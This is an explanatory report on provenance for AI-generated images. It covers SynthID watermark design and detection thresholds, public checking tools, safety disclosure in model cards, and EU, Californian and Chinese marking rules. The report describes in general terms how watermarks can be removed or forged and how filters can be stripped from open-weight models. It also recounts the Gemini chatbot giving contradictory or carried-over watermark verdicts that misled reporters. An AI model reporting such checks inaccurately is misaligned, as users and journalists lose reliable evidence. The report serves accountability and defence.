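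Some of the security flaws come from attempts to protect privacy. The Pixel excludes the location from the hash so that people can remove it later without breaking the signature, but this also lets a forger replace it. C2PA made checks for revoked certificates optional because the method it permits queries an outside service about a particular certificate, which can reveal what somebody is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a complete list of revoked certificates would be safer and more private, but the standard forbids this. They seem to be right, since downloading the whole list doesn't reveal which certificate somebody wants to check.

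Leaving out names also makes it harder for targets of abuse to identify the abuser. A woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself may learn from the manifest which company's tool made it, but not who used the tool. To find out, she would need the company's account records, perhaps through the police or a court, which is slow. But putting the user's name in every file would identify millions of harmless users to anyone who downloaded their pictures, including stalkers.

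## Invisible watermarks and public verification tools

An invisible watermark is part of the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot that discards the signed manifest. Google and OpenAI use Google DeepMind's SynthID. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, by Google's count, more than 100 billion images and videos carried the watermark by May 2026. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), written by the team that built SynthID, is the fullest public account of how it works.

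### Training an encoder and a detector

Some early watermarks hid a message in the least important bits of each pixel, where common edits easily destroyed it. SynthID instead learns where to put its signal. It consists of two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a detector that looks for it. Developers train the two together by repeating these steps:

1. The encoder takes an image and produces a slightly altered copy.
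2. The software applies random edits to the original and the copy, such as compression, cropping or resizing.
3. The detector gives each edited image a score for how likely it is to contain the mark.
4. The software adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's mistakes, while keeping the visible change to the image below a fixed limit.

In symbols, x is the image, f is the encoder, g is the detector, τ is a random edit, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Training looks for the f and g that

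minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where d measures how different the marked copy looks and ε is the limit. The second penalty is there because a detector that answered "marked" every time would never miss a watermark.

The encoder runs after the generator has finished the picture. Gowal and colleagues chose this design so that one watermark could cover every Google image model, including future ones. Building the mark into the generation process instead can leave quality untouched, but it ties the detector to a particular model and may make the pictures less varied. Marking a finished picture always changes it slightly and adds a little time to each request.

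### Visibility, robustness and payload

A watermark can also carry a message, called the payload, which might identify the company or model that made the picture. A stronger signal survives more editing and can hold a longer message, but it is easier to see. Developers therefore have to trade invisibility, robustness and payload against one another.

To test invisibility, Gowal and colleagues first tried to pick out the marked image from side-by-side pairs. They aimed for a watermark that they could identify only about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. They then asked outside raters to look for flaws in single images, some marked and some not, and collected 10,000 ratings for each of several watermarks. SynthID caused the smallest increase in reported flaws.

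StegaStamp, an older academic watermark, altered images the most of the watermarks compared. Its detector found nearly every mark after added noise or a loss of image quality, but only about 25% after spatial changes such as rotating and cropping. Buyers therefore need test results for the edits that their own pictures will go through.

Images such as a plain logo or a nearly uniform sky are hard to watermark because they have little detail in which to hide a signal. Gowal and colleagues say a developer can choose to leave such images unmarked.

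The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners carries a 136-bit payload. After edits of random strength, its detector read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If the errors were independent, about 57% of images would have all 136 bits right. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in badly damaged images. Developers can compensate for errors by repeating important information within the payload. SynthID also detects the mark separately from reading its message, so it can find a mark even when the message is unreadable.

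The payload lets several companies share one watermarking system and still tell their images apart. It could also identify users, since 33 bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a unique number, but OpenAI chooses to leave such details out.

### From a score to an answer

The detector produces a score, and the developer has to decide how high it must be to count as a hit. Consider a simple watermark that puts the same secret sequence of 100 ones and zeros into every marked image. The detector reads 100 bits from a picture and counts how many match the sequence. An unmarked picture contains no message, so each bit should match half the time by luck. The chance of k or more matches is then:

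chance of a false alarm = [C(100, k) + C(100, k+1) + … + C(100, 100)] ÷ 2¹⁰⁰

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 100. The last column of the table assumes that editing has damaged a marked picture so that the detector reads each bit correctly 85% of the time.

| Matches required | Unmarked images wrongly flagged | Damaged marked images missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.8% | About 3 in 10 billion |
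| 70 | About 4 in 100,000 | About 4 in 100,000 |
| 80 | About 6 in 10 billion | 7% |
| 90 | About 2 in 100 million billion | 90% |

A large platform handles so many pictures that a threshold of 80 is usually a better compromise than 70. Among a billion unmarked images, a threshold of 70 would wrongly flag about 39,000, whereas 80 would probably flag none. The higher threshold misses 7% of the damaged marked images, but this is usually acceptable because a false alarm may lead people to dismiss a genuine photograph.

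Gowal and colleagues warn against treating the bits as fair coin flips, because the bits that a detector reads from an unmarked image can be related to one another. If they always came in blocks of five that matched or failed together, the detector would effectively have 20 coin flips instead of 100. The chance of at least 80% matching would then rise from 6 in 10 billion to about 0.6%. That is about one false alarm for every 170 unmarked images, where the coin-flip calculation predicts almost none.

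Gowal and colleagues therefore set the threshold by measurement. They run the detector on a collection of images that they know to be unmarked, and then compare a new picture's score with those scores:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + total number of unmarked images)

To keep false alarms to 1 in 1,000, the developer reports a watermark only when p is 0.001 or less. With n unmarked images in the collection, p can't fall below 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm limit of one in a million requires at least 999,999 unmarked images, which must resemble the pictures people will check. The developer can run the same comparison against marked images and have the tool report an inconclusive result when the score doesn't clearly fit either group.

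### Google's test results

For their main robustness test, Gowal and colleagues watermarked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied 30 common kinds of edit. They set each watermark's detection threshold so that the false-alarm rate averaged 0.1% across the most severe versions of those edits. WAM, developed by Meta researchers, performed best among the other watermarks.

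| Edits applied | SynthID found | WAM found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All kinds, most severe | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several edits combined, most severe | 98.06% | 55.96% |

The bottom row may be the closest to what happens online, where a picture is often cropped, captioned and compressed as users share it. SynthID missed about 1 in 50 of the images in that row, compared with 1 in 360 across all the severe edits.

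These are excellent results, but Google ran the comparison, chose the edits, and trains SynthID to withstand a wide range of edits. The other watermarks may not have been prepared in the same way. The test also used the version of SynthID for partners, so the detectors inside Google's own products may perform differently. It covered only ordinary edits, so the 99.72% figure does not measure how often SynthID survives a deliberate attack.

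### Watermark detectors and appearance classifiers

A watermark detector checks a picture for a signal that somebody added to it. Many "AI detectors" are instead classifiers that estimate from a picture's appearance whether a model made it. They can work on unmarked pictures, but they rely on patterns that generators happen to leave behind, and a new generator may leave different ones.

OpenAI first tried a classifier, according to *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image*, a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups. OpenAI said that motivated people could evade watermarks relatively easily, and it hoped a classifier would cope better with simple changes to an image. It was cautious about releasing the classifier because it had already withdrawn an inaccurate one for text.

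OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) reports that, in internal tests, the company's classifier for detecting DALL·E 3 images recognised about 98% of them and wrongly flagged less than about 0.5% of images not made by AI. If a newsroom used it to check 100 DALL·E 3 images and 9,900 photographs, those rates would mean flagging about 98 of the DALL·E 3 images and up to about 50 photographs, so up to about a third of the flags would be wrong.

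More of the newsroom's flags would be wrong if some of the other pictures came from rival generators, because the classifier attributed 5–10% of those to DALL·E 3. With 1,000 of them in the pile, 50–60% of the flags would be wrong. Those misattributions wouldn't matter to somebody who only wanted to know whether AI had made a picture, but they would mislead anybody trying to trace its source.

The same arithmetic applies to watermark detectors. If the 100 DALL·E 3 images had carried SynthID, a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would have flagged all or nearly all of them, along with about ten of the others, so roughly 9% of its flags would have been wrong. A developer can reduce that share much further with a stricter threshold, because a watermark separates marked from unmarked images far better than appearance does.

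A third method is to search a database of everything the generator has made. The developer stores a compact fingerprint of each picture and looks for a close match to the image being checked. This also works on images that are hard to watermark, but storage costs money and false matches become more common as the database grows. Gowal and colleagues explored using this kind of search alongside SynthID.

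### OpenAI's move to SynthID

In its April 2026 card for Images 2.0, OpenAI announced an "imperceptible, robust, and content-specific watermark". "Content-specific" presumably means that the pattern depends on the picture, which makes it harder to copy a mark from one image to another. OpenAI didn't name the technology or publish any test results. It described the checking tools as internal, and without a public detector, nobody outside the company could check a picture for the mark.

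On May 19, OpenAI announced that it would put SynthID in images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, and opened a preview of a public checking page. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether that page can also read the unnamed April watermark. In July the company added an API that lets other organisations build the check into their own software.

The verification page checks for OpenAI's SynthID watermark and for a trusted C2PA manifest from OpenAI. It doesn't cover other companies' images. Some images from OpenAI's models may also have no watermark, because coverage depends on the product, file type and date. Companies that use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service have to ask Microsoft which models add the watermark.

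OpenAI has also become more careful about what a hit means. In August, it told users that a hit showed its tools had generated or exported the content. On its help page, it now says only that an OpenAI tool "likely processed" the content. The newer wording is better because a real photograph brightened with ChatGPT may carry the same watermark as a generated image.

### When the tool finds nothing

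If OpenAI's tool finds neither signal, it does not determine whether the picture came from OpenAI. The picture may be older than the watermark or come from an unsupported product, or editing may have destroyed both signals. The tool can't distinguish those cases from a photograph made without AI.

Finding no signal is still some evidence about where a picture came from. Suppose people upload 1,000 pictures, of which 100 come from OpenAI, 200 from other companies' generators and 700 from cameras. The tool finds a signal in 80 of the OpenAI pictures and in none of the others. OpenAI's share of the remaining 920 pictures is about 2%, down from 10% of the original set. But 220 of the 920, or 24%, are still AI-generated, down from 30%. A user who gets no signal therefore learns quite a lot about whether OpenAI made the picture, but very little about what users usually want to know, which is whether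 any AI made it.

Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for the check built into its Gemini chatbot, says that if Gemini finds no watermark, Google's AI didn't create or edit the picture. The same page later says that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. These statements contradict each other, and users should rely on the second.

### Google's detector and the Gemini chatbot

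Google opened the SynthID Detector, a separate website, to a limited group of testers in 2025 and to everyone in October 2026. The site recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). It is more useful than Gemini or OpenAI's page, each of which detects only its own company's watermarks. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

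The site is "not a general AI detector", according to its own text. Rijo reports that, according to the FAQ, users should submit the highest-quality copy of a file, and the system can, very rarely, find a watermark in an unmarked file. The documents Rijo examined give no accuracy rates. Even rare errors could affect many people, because Google's checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome handle more than 1 million requests a day, according to Kitson (2026), in *Google's AI content detector now available to the public*. If 900,000 of those files were unmarked and the false-alarm rate were the 0.1% used in Google's tests, there would be 900 false alarms a day. Google may well use a stricter threshold, but it should publish the rate.

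The site also gives less detail about images than Google originally described. Google's 2025 announcement, *SynthID Detector*, said the tool would highlight the parts of the content most likely to contain the watermark. Rijo reports that the public version does this for sections of video and audio but shows only whether an image has a watermark. If only one corner of a photograph had been altered, the watermark's location would have been the most useful information.

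Another problem with Gemini's check is that a chatbot reports the detector's result. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest, although another version of the scene showed her composed. *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored* (2026) reports that when The Intercept's reporters asked Gemini to check the picture for SynthID, it first said that the picture contained Google's markers. The Intercept published a story on that basis. When asked again, Gemini called the picture an authentic photograph, and on the third attempt it said that Google's AI hadn't made it.

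Google couldn't reproduce the first answer and didn't explain the discrepancy. The second answer didn't mention SynthID, so Gemini may not have run the detector that time. The other two answers contradicted each other about the watermark. Outsiders had no other way to check, so they couldn't tell whether the detector or the chatbot had made the mistake.

*Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes a clearer fault, which the fact-checking site Lead Stories found in July. Schenk opened four chats with Gemini, uploaded a real or AI-generated file to each, asked about the watermark, and then repeated the question with a file of the opposite kind. In all four chats, Gemini gave the second file the first file's result. A genuine video could therefore fail the check because someone had uploaded a fake one earlier in the same chat. Google told Schenk on July 16 that it had fixed the problem, and Lead Stories'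 tests seemed to confirm this.

A journalist should prefer a standalone checking page to a chatbot, check one file at a time, and keep the exact file and a record of the result. The Intercept hadn't saved the wording of its first question, which made the discrepancy harder to investigate.

### Removal and forgery

Determined people have removed invisible watermarks from AI images and forged them on pictures that AI didn't make. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that learned watermarks are vulnerable to both and that perfect security is impossible. They aim to make the important attacks as difficult and expensive as possible.

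Removing a watermark can help someone pass off a fake as a photograph, but a careful checker should draw no conclusion from a missing watermark, since many images have none. Forging one can do more damage per picture, because people treat a detected watermark as strong evidence that an image is AI-generated. A politician caught on camera could point to a forged watermark as proof that the photograph is fake. As with manifests, they could also get a genuine watermark by making a trivial edit to the photograph with a real AI tool. A detected watermark therefore shouldn't settle whether an event happened.

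How much an attacker can do depends partly on access to the detector. An attacker with unlimited checks could keep trying until an attempt worked, so developers have a reason to keep the detector's inner workings secret and limit its use. Gemini allows about ten image checks a day, and the terms of Google's public site ban bulk checking by software. Such restrictions also make it hard for outside researchers to measure how often the detectors fail.

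Developers can update a detector when they discover a new attack, but they can't change the watermark in images that people have already downloaded, so they have to keep detecting old versions of the watermark for as long as those images circulate. Each additional detector adds false alarms. Ten independent detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images would together flag about 1%.

OpenAI argues that manifests and watermarks cover each other's weaknesses, since a manifest holds more detail and a watermark survives more editing. This is convincing for accidental losses. For example, if uploading strips the manifest from 90% of pictures, editing destroys the watermark in 2%, and these losses are independent, only 1.8% of pictures lose both. EU rules also call for more than one kind of mark.

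The layers give much less protection against someone trying to hide a picture's origin. Discarding the manifest takes no skill, so the watermark is the only real obstacle. Adding a fingerprint database would help more against forgery. Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a watermark only if the picture also matches one that the generator made, and an attacker can't create that match by altering pixels alone. This would probably stop most forgeries on camera photographs, though not the trick of making a small edit with a real AI tool.

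OpenAI has decided to adopt a watermark without withdrawing its 2024 judgement that motivated people can evade watermarks. The two positions are compatible because most people who share an AI picture aren't trying to hide where it came from. A watermark that survives their crops and screenshots is useful even if a skilled forger can defeat it.

### Images that the public tools cannot identify

None of these tools can identify images from a generator that adds no mark. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID to make AI-generated images easier* points out that many makers of AI image tools have little incentive to adopt provenance standards. Someone planning a deception can use one of those tools, which is easier than attacking SynthID. As more large companies adopt the watermark, a growing share of unmarked AI images may come from people who intend to deceive.

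Watermarks are harder still to secure in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gowal and colleagues list as an advantage of their design that developers can easily turn the watermark on or off, but users who download the model can do the same. Building the watermark into the model itself would make it harder to skip, but users can also modify the model and study it in private for as long as they like. Gowal and colleagues say that security for open models still needs work.

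Some pictures have an invisible mark that the public can't read, as OpenAI's did in April. Other marks can be read only through a company's own page, so a person who doesn't know where a picture came from has to try several pages. Google's shared site reduces this problem for pictures from companies that use SynthID.

People can't check images by hand as fast as they generate them. They make more than 500 million images a day with OpenAI's tools alone, but run only about 1 million checks a day through Google's. Most images will be checked only if platforms automatically check every upload, and Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to eventually work at that scale. The public tools don't allow this yet. Google's site bars automated bulk use, and OpenAI's API covers only OpenAI's marks and reserves its higher limits for public-interest work such as fact-checking and research.

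## What developers disclose and what the law requires

EU law now requires developers of image generators to mark the pictures as AI-made, but it doesn't require them to publish how often their filters fail. OpenAI publishes failure rates voluntarily. Google leaves them out of its image model cards, and xAI doesn't seem to publish a model card for its image generator.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI compared

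The table compares OpenAI's September card for Images 2.5 with Google DeepMind's June model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026). OpenAI has since released a card for Images 2.6. The xAI column is nearly empty because a search found no model card for Grok Imagine, the company's image generator.

| | OpenAI, Images 2.5 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | xAI, Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
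| Red-teaming method | Automated test on prompts that OpenAI designed | Specialist human teams, plus automated and human evaluations | None found |
| Failure rates | 1.09% and 1.41% of adversarial prompts, for its two models | None | None found |
| Sample sizes | None | None | None found |
| Over-refusal | None | None | None found |
| Rules on real people | No political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes | None in the card | No real people in revealing clothes, for the Grok account on X |
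| Bias figures | None | None | None found |
| Marking | C2PA metadata and SynthID | None in the card, though Google uses both | None found |
| Stated limits | Grader errors, uneven sample sizes, fixed test set | Image quality only | None found |

Meta, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs also make image generators. The comparison doesn't cover their safety reports, so their absence from the table isn't evidence that they publish less.

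OpenAI's column has three gaps of its own: sample sizes, over-refusal and bias. The company published at least some figures on all three for 4o image generation in March 2025, so its disclosure on these points has got worse.

OpenAI has also changed what it counts as a failure. In the 2.5 card, it says it used to match content against a list of harm categories and now judges the risk of real harm from the output. This is probably a better test, because a grader no longer has to fail a harmless picture for containing something on the list. But it leaves more to judgement, and the change may partly explain why Images 2.0 scored differently in April and September. If Google published a failure rate, readers would need to know which approach it had used before comparing that rate with OpenAI's.

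### Google's image model cards

Google DeepMind published two earlier cards in the same series, *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (November 2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (February 2026). Users know the models as Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2. All three cards contain detailed results for image quality but none for safety.

To measure quality, Google has people compare images side by side and converts their choices into Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer the higher-rated model's image:

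share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

The June card contains 130 of these scores, each with a margin of error, from 13 tests of nine models, one of them in two modes. Google published the scores even though an OpenAI model that it lists as "GPT 2" beat Flash-Lite on all 13 tests. On editing text inside an image, the OpenAI model led by at least 210 points, which implies that people would prefer its edit more than three-quarters of the time.

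Google names four kinds of safety checks: evaluations during and after training, red-teaming by specialist teams, evaluations by people outside the development team, and a review before release. The evaluators outside the team are presumably still Google employees. Google doesn't say how many forbidden requests the testers tried, how many succeeded, or what it fixed as a result.

The safety sections hardly change from card to card. Google lists the same six mitigations each time, including dataset filtering and product-level filters, and the same six weaknesses in image quality. The weaknesses include blurry small text, sometimes garbled long paragraphs, confusion between left and right, and a user's sketch lines staying in the finished picture. Google does not report in the cards how often a model would produce fake nude images of real people.

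Google's list of forbidden content seems to come from its rules for chatbots. It includes medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus but doesn't specifically mention deepfakes. The list also includes harassment and sexually explicit content, which would cover some abuse of real people but not a convincing fake photograph of a politician at a clinic.

Google DeepMind says on its product page for Nano Banana 2 that it evaluates the model for child safety and representation. It therefore seems to have some results on how the model portrays people, which would be particularly useful after the Gemini episode of February 2024, but it publishes no figures on that page.

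For more detail on safety, Google refers readers of each image card to the card for the underlying language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* then refer readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations and acceptable uses. These cards describe models that write text, so any safety results in them wouldn't show how often an image model draws something it shouldn't.

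Google also assesses severe risks from its image models by relying on tests of a text model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found that Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't reach any "critical capability level", the company's term for a threshold of severe risk, so it inferred that the two 3.1 image models were unlikely to reach one. OpenAI reasoned similarly about 4o image generation, but an expert's review of Images 2.0 later led it to add biological safeguards. Google advertises its image models for "complex infographics" and "intricate diagrams", so it has good reason to test what a diagram adds to a written answer.

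### Reasons for withholding failure rates

Google doesn't explain in the cards why it left out its safety results. The common argument that publishing such figures helps attackers is as weak for overall failure rates here as it is for CSAM classifiers. A breakdown by category is more sensitive because it shows where the filters are weakest, but an attacker could find that out in an afternoon, and a developer can withhold the details of a weakness until after fixing it.

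A more serious worry is that readers will misinterpret the figures. A journalist could wrongly apply OpenAI's 1.09% to everyday use, for example, so that figure needs explaining. The 130 Elo scores that Google publishes need explaining too.

From a company's point of view, competition is probably the best reason not to publish safety test results. A developer that tests rigorously and reports a 3% failure rate will look worse than one that tests less rigorously and reports 1%, and may look worse than one that reports nothing. No developer can solve this alone, because the first to publish puts itself at a disadvantage. Removing that disadvantage would require a shared test run by an outside body, or a legal duty on every developer to publish.

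Lawyers may also advise developers against publishing failure rates, because a claimant or regulator could quote any figure above zero as evidence that the safeguards sometimes fail. Withholding the figures offers limited protection, though, since authorities can ask for internal results, and a developer that never measured its failures will struggle to show that its safeguards work.

For now, a school choosing between Google and OpenAI can compare how well their models edit text, but not how often each lets through a sexual picture of a pupil, which is much more important for the school to know.

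### Open-weight models

Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the Flux image models, releases some of its generators as open weights. An open-weight developer can supply filters with the model and require in the licence that people use them. But someone who runs the model on their own computer can delete the filters, and the developer won't know.

Which test results matter depends on whether a model runs on the developer's servers or can be downloaded. In OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0, 22% of the standard-mode images broke the policy before filtering, and under 1% got through afterwards. The lower figure matters for a product that runs on OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI released the same model for download, people who removed the filters would get forbidden images at the higher rate.

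Users can also retrain an open-weight model on a small set of pictures, a process called fine-tuning. This can teach it a particular person's face or restore its ability to draw nudity after the developer removed nude pictures from the training data. The developer should therefore publish failure rates with the filters on, with them off, and after the kind of fine-tuning that a hobbyist could afford. The failure rate after fine-tuning would be only a minimum, because someone may fine-tune the model more skilfully after its release.

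Several other safeguards disappear. The developer has no user accounts to review, and it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. By contrast, when OpenAI improves an output filter, every user of its product gets the new version at once.

Open weights do help with testing, because outsiders can study the bare model without usage limits or the risk of a ban. They could measure failure rates that the developer chose not to publish, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can check its 22% figure. But the tests would come after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

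The law on marking also treats a model differently from a finished product. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, explains that the EU's marking duty applies to a complete open-source system but not to a component such as a model on its own. For example, a small company that builds a poster-making app around downloaded weights has to mark the posters. Slaughter and May (2026), another law firm, reports that the first draft of the EU's code on marking would have placed firm obligations on model developers who signed it. The final version only encourages them to build marking into the model. The final wording matches the AI Act, which regulates marking at the system level, but it leaves the work to everyone who builds on a model instead of the one company that knows it well.

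### The EU's marking duty

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. Article 50(2) requires providers to ensure that software can recognise their system's output as AI-generated or manipulated. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Providers that fail to comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

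The December deadline matters most for older models. If OpenAI still offers GPT Image 1 and 1.5 in the EU, for example, it has to mark their output, even though its promise to add Content Credentials doesn't cover them.

Article 50(4), which covers visible labels, has required deployers since August 2 to disclose that a deepfake is AI-made, with lighter rules for art and satire. The Commission's guidelines, finalised on July 20, define deepfakes broadly enough to include a photorealistic portrait of an invented person. But they don't treat a social network as a deployer if it only distributes other people's pictures. Article 50(4) therefore won't by itself close the labelling gaps that Indicator found on Instagram and TikTok, although the guidelines encourage platforms to help.

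#### What the code asks for

The AI Act leaves the choice of marking method open. On June 10, 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that fills in the details without adding legal duties. In July, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance. Signing it doesn't prove that a company complies, but Reed Smith expects signatories to face more predictable enforcement, and authorities may take adherence into account when they set fines.

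For images, the code generally requires at least two layers of marking, because no single method is reliable enough. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that one layer must be metadata with a digital signature and a secure timestamp, and the other an invisible watermark. OpenAI's combination of C2PA and SynthID fits this description. Fingerprint databases are optional, and so are detectors that rely on a picture's appearance, which the code describes as too immature.

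Signatories must also offer a detector, normally for free. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. Journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and several other groups must always get free, unlimited access. This could considerably help outside testing, which usage limits have restricted, but an attacker posing as a researcher would also get unlimited checks.

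By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each company's page in turn. They can do this in several ways:

- Connect their detectors through a standard public interface that sends each query to the right one.
- Embed a publicly readable signpost in each image that shows which detector to use.
- Join a shared detector run by a consortium of signatories.
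- Find another solution that works about as well.

Google's public SynthID site may be the nearest thing to a shared detector, since it already recognises SynthID watermarks from several companies. But Google, not a consortium, runs the site, and it reads only SynthID, so a signatory that uses a different watermark would need another solution.

The code also requires providers to use marks that withstand ordinary processing such as screenshots, and to have terms of use that forbid removing the marks. Slaughter and May point out that the law leaves it unclear how far the generator's provider or the platform would be liable if somebody strips a robust mark from a deepfake and the picture spreads.

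#### Who has signed

The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on November 18, of which 103 had signed the section on marking. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs. Adobe, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list.

Whether a company has signed is a poor guide to how well it marks its images. Adobe, one of the C2PA standard's main promoters, hasn't signed. Meta has signed, but in March its own AI website didn't seem to add Content Credentials. Companies that don't sign can comply with the AI Act by other means, but they can expect more questions from the authorities.

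Google announced on July 24 that it would sign the EU's code of practice on transparency. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented the decision as a continuation of Google's work on C2PA and SynthID. Google already used both kinds of mark, so the code probably required fewer changes from it than from a company starting from nothing.

### The ban on nudification tools

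A deepfake can seriously harm the person it shows even when it is marked, and the EU has added a separate prohibition for the worst cases. Since December 2, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without that person's consent. A companion provision bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to Jarovsky, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI-generated content.

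The EU's nudification ban also covers apps that don't advertise nudification. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against nudified images, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. A general-purpose generator with weak filters could therefore break the law even if its developer never intended it to make nude pictures.

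The ban's wording may leave out many of the bikini edits that prompted the public outcry over Grok. A picture of a woman in a bikini doesn't ordinarily show her intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so a narrow reading of the ban would permit the edit. The ban also covers only realistic material, which excludes a humiliating naked cartoon of a classmate. Other laws may still apply to such pictures, but a developer that designs its filters around the ban alone will miss a lot of abuse.

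Consent is the hardest part to enforce. The law requires it to be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and to cover the particular image. A filter can't establish any of that from a photograph and a prompt, so a developer has to either refuse all realistic nude images of identifiable people or build a reliable way to verify consent. Refusal is much simpler and seems the right choice for a general-purpose product.

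It is also unclear how a developer would show that its safeguards are adequate. In OpenAI's September test, one of the Images 2.5 models apparently showed a violating image for 1 of 193 sexual prompts. The law sets no numerical limit to compare this rate with, and OpenAI's category mixes real people with invented ones. A separate test could use uploaded photographs of consenting adults. For CSAM, a direct test would be illegal in the United States, so a developer there can only offer indirect evidence.

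The Commission has drafted guidelines on the ban, which may settle some of this. The consultation on them runs until January 8, 2027, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Developers therefore have to comply with the ban before they know how the Commission will interpret it.

Vergnolle questions whether new provisions are the best response when the EU hasn't yet enforced the ones that already applied to Grok. The objection has some force, because X left Grok out of its risk reports under the Digital Services Act. But the Act puts its heaviest duties on very large platforms. The new ban fills a gap because it also covers small nudification apps with no social network attached.

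### Marking rules in California and China

California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed a hidden disclosure of the provider, the system and the time of creation in each generated image. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start date for these duties to August 2, 2026.

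The same amendment extends the law to platforms from January 2027. Large social networks will have to preserve provenance data where that is technically feasible, and websites that offer models for download may not knowingly host a generative system that doesn't mark its output. The hosting rule deals with open weights more directly than the EU's code does, because a hosting site can refuse a model before thousands of people have copied it. However, the rule can't stop someone who has downloaded a model from switching off the marking.

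China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. Providers must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and a visible label on any picture that could mislead the public. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must first explain that the user will be responsible for labelling it, and must keep records for at least six months. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers when a picture is or may be AI-made.

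| | Hidden mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Required from providers | Required from deployers for deepfakes |
| California | Required from large providers | Large providers must offer it |
| China | Required from providers | Required where a picture could mislead, unless the user asks for a version without it |

A developer that sells one product in the EU, California and China could meet much of what the first two require with C2PA metadata and an invisible watermark, but China also requires a visible label by default. China's record-keeping rule also raises a privacy problem, because a record of who asked for an unlabelled picture could identify satirists as well as fraudsters.

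### Duties to publish test results

None of these marking rules requires a developer to publish its red-teaming results, over-refusal rate or bias figures. A company could mark every image correctly even if its filters failed to block half of the forbidden ones. The nudification ban covers what a system can produce and requires safeguards, but it does not require a public report on how well they work.

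Some laws and codes on the most powerful AI models come closer to requiring developers to disclose safety tests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. If an image model were large enough to qualify, this requirement could cover tests like OpenAI's on biological weapons, but not tests of whether the model will make nude pictures of classmates or how often it shows doctors as women.

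The EU also has a voluntary code from 2025 for general-purpose AI models, with a chapter on safety and security. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused the whole code. Developers who follow the safety chapter report their risk assessments to the EU's AI Office, which may therefore see results that the public never will. Those results concern severe risks from the underlying model more than ordinary abuse of an image generator.
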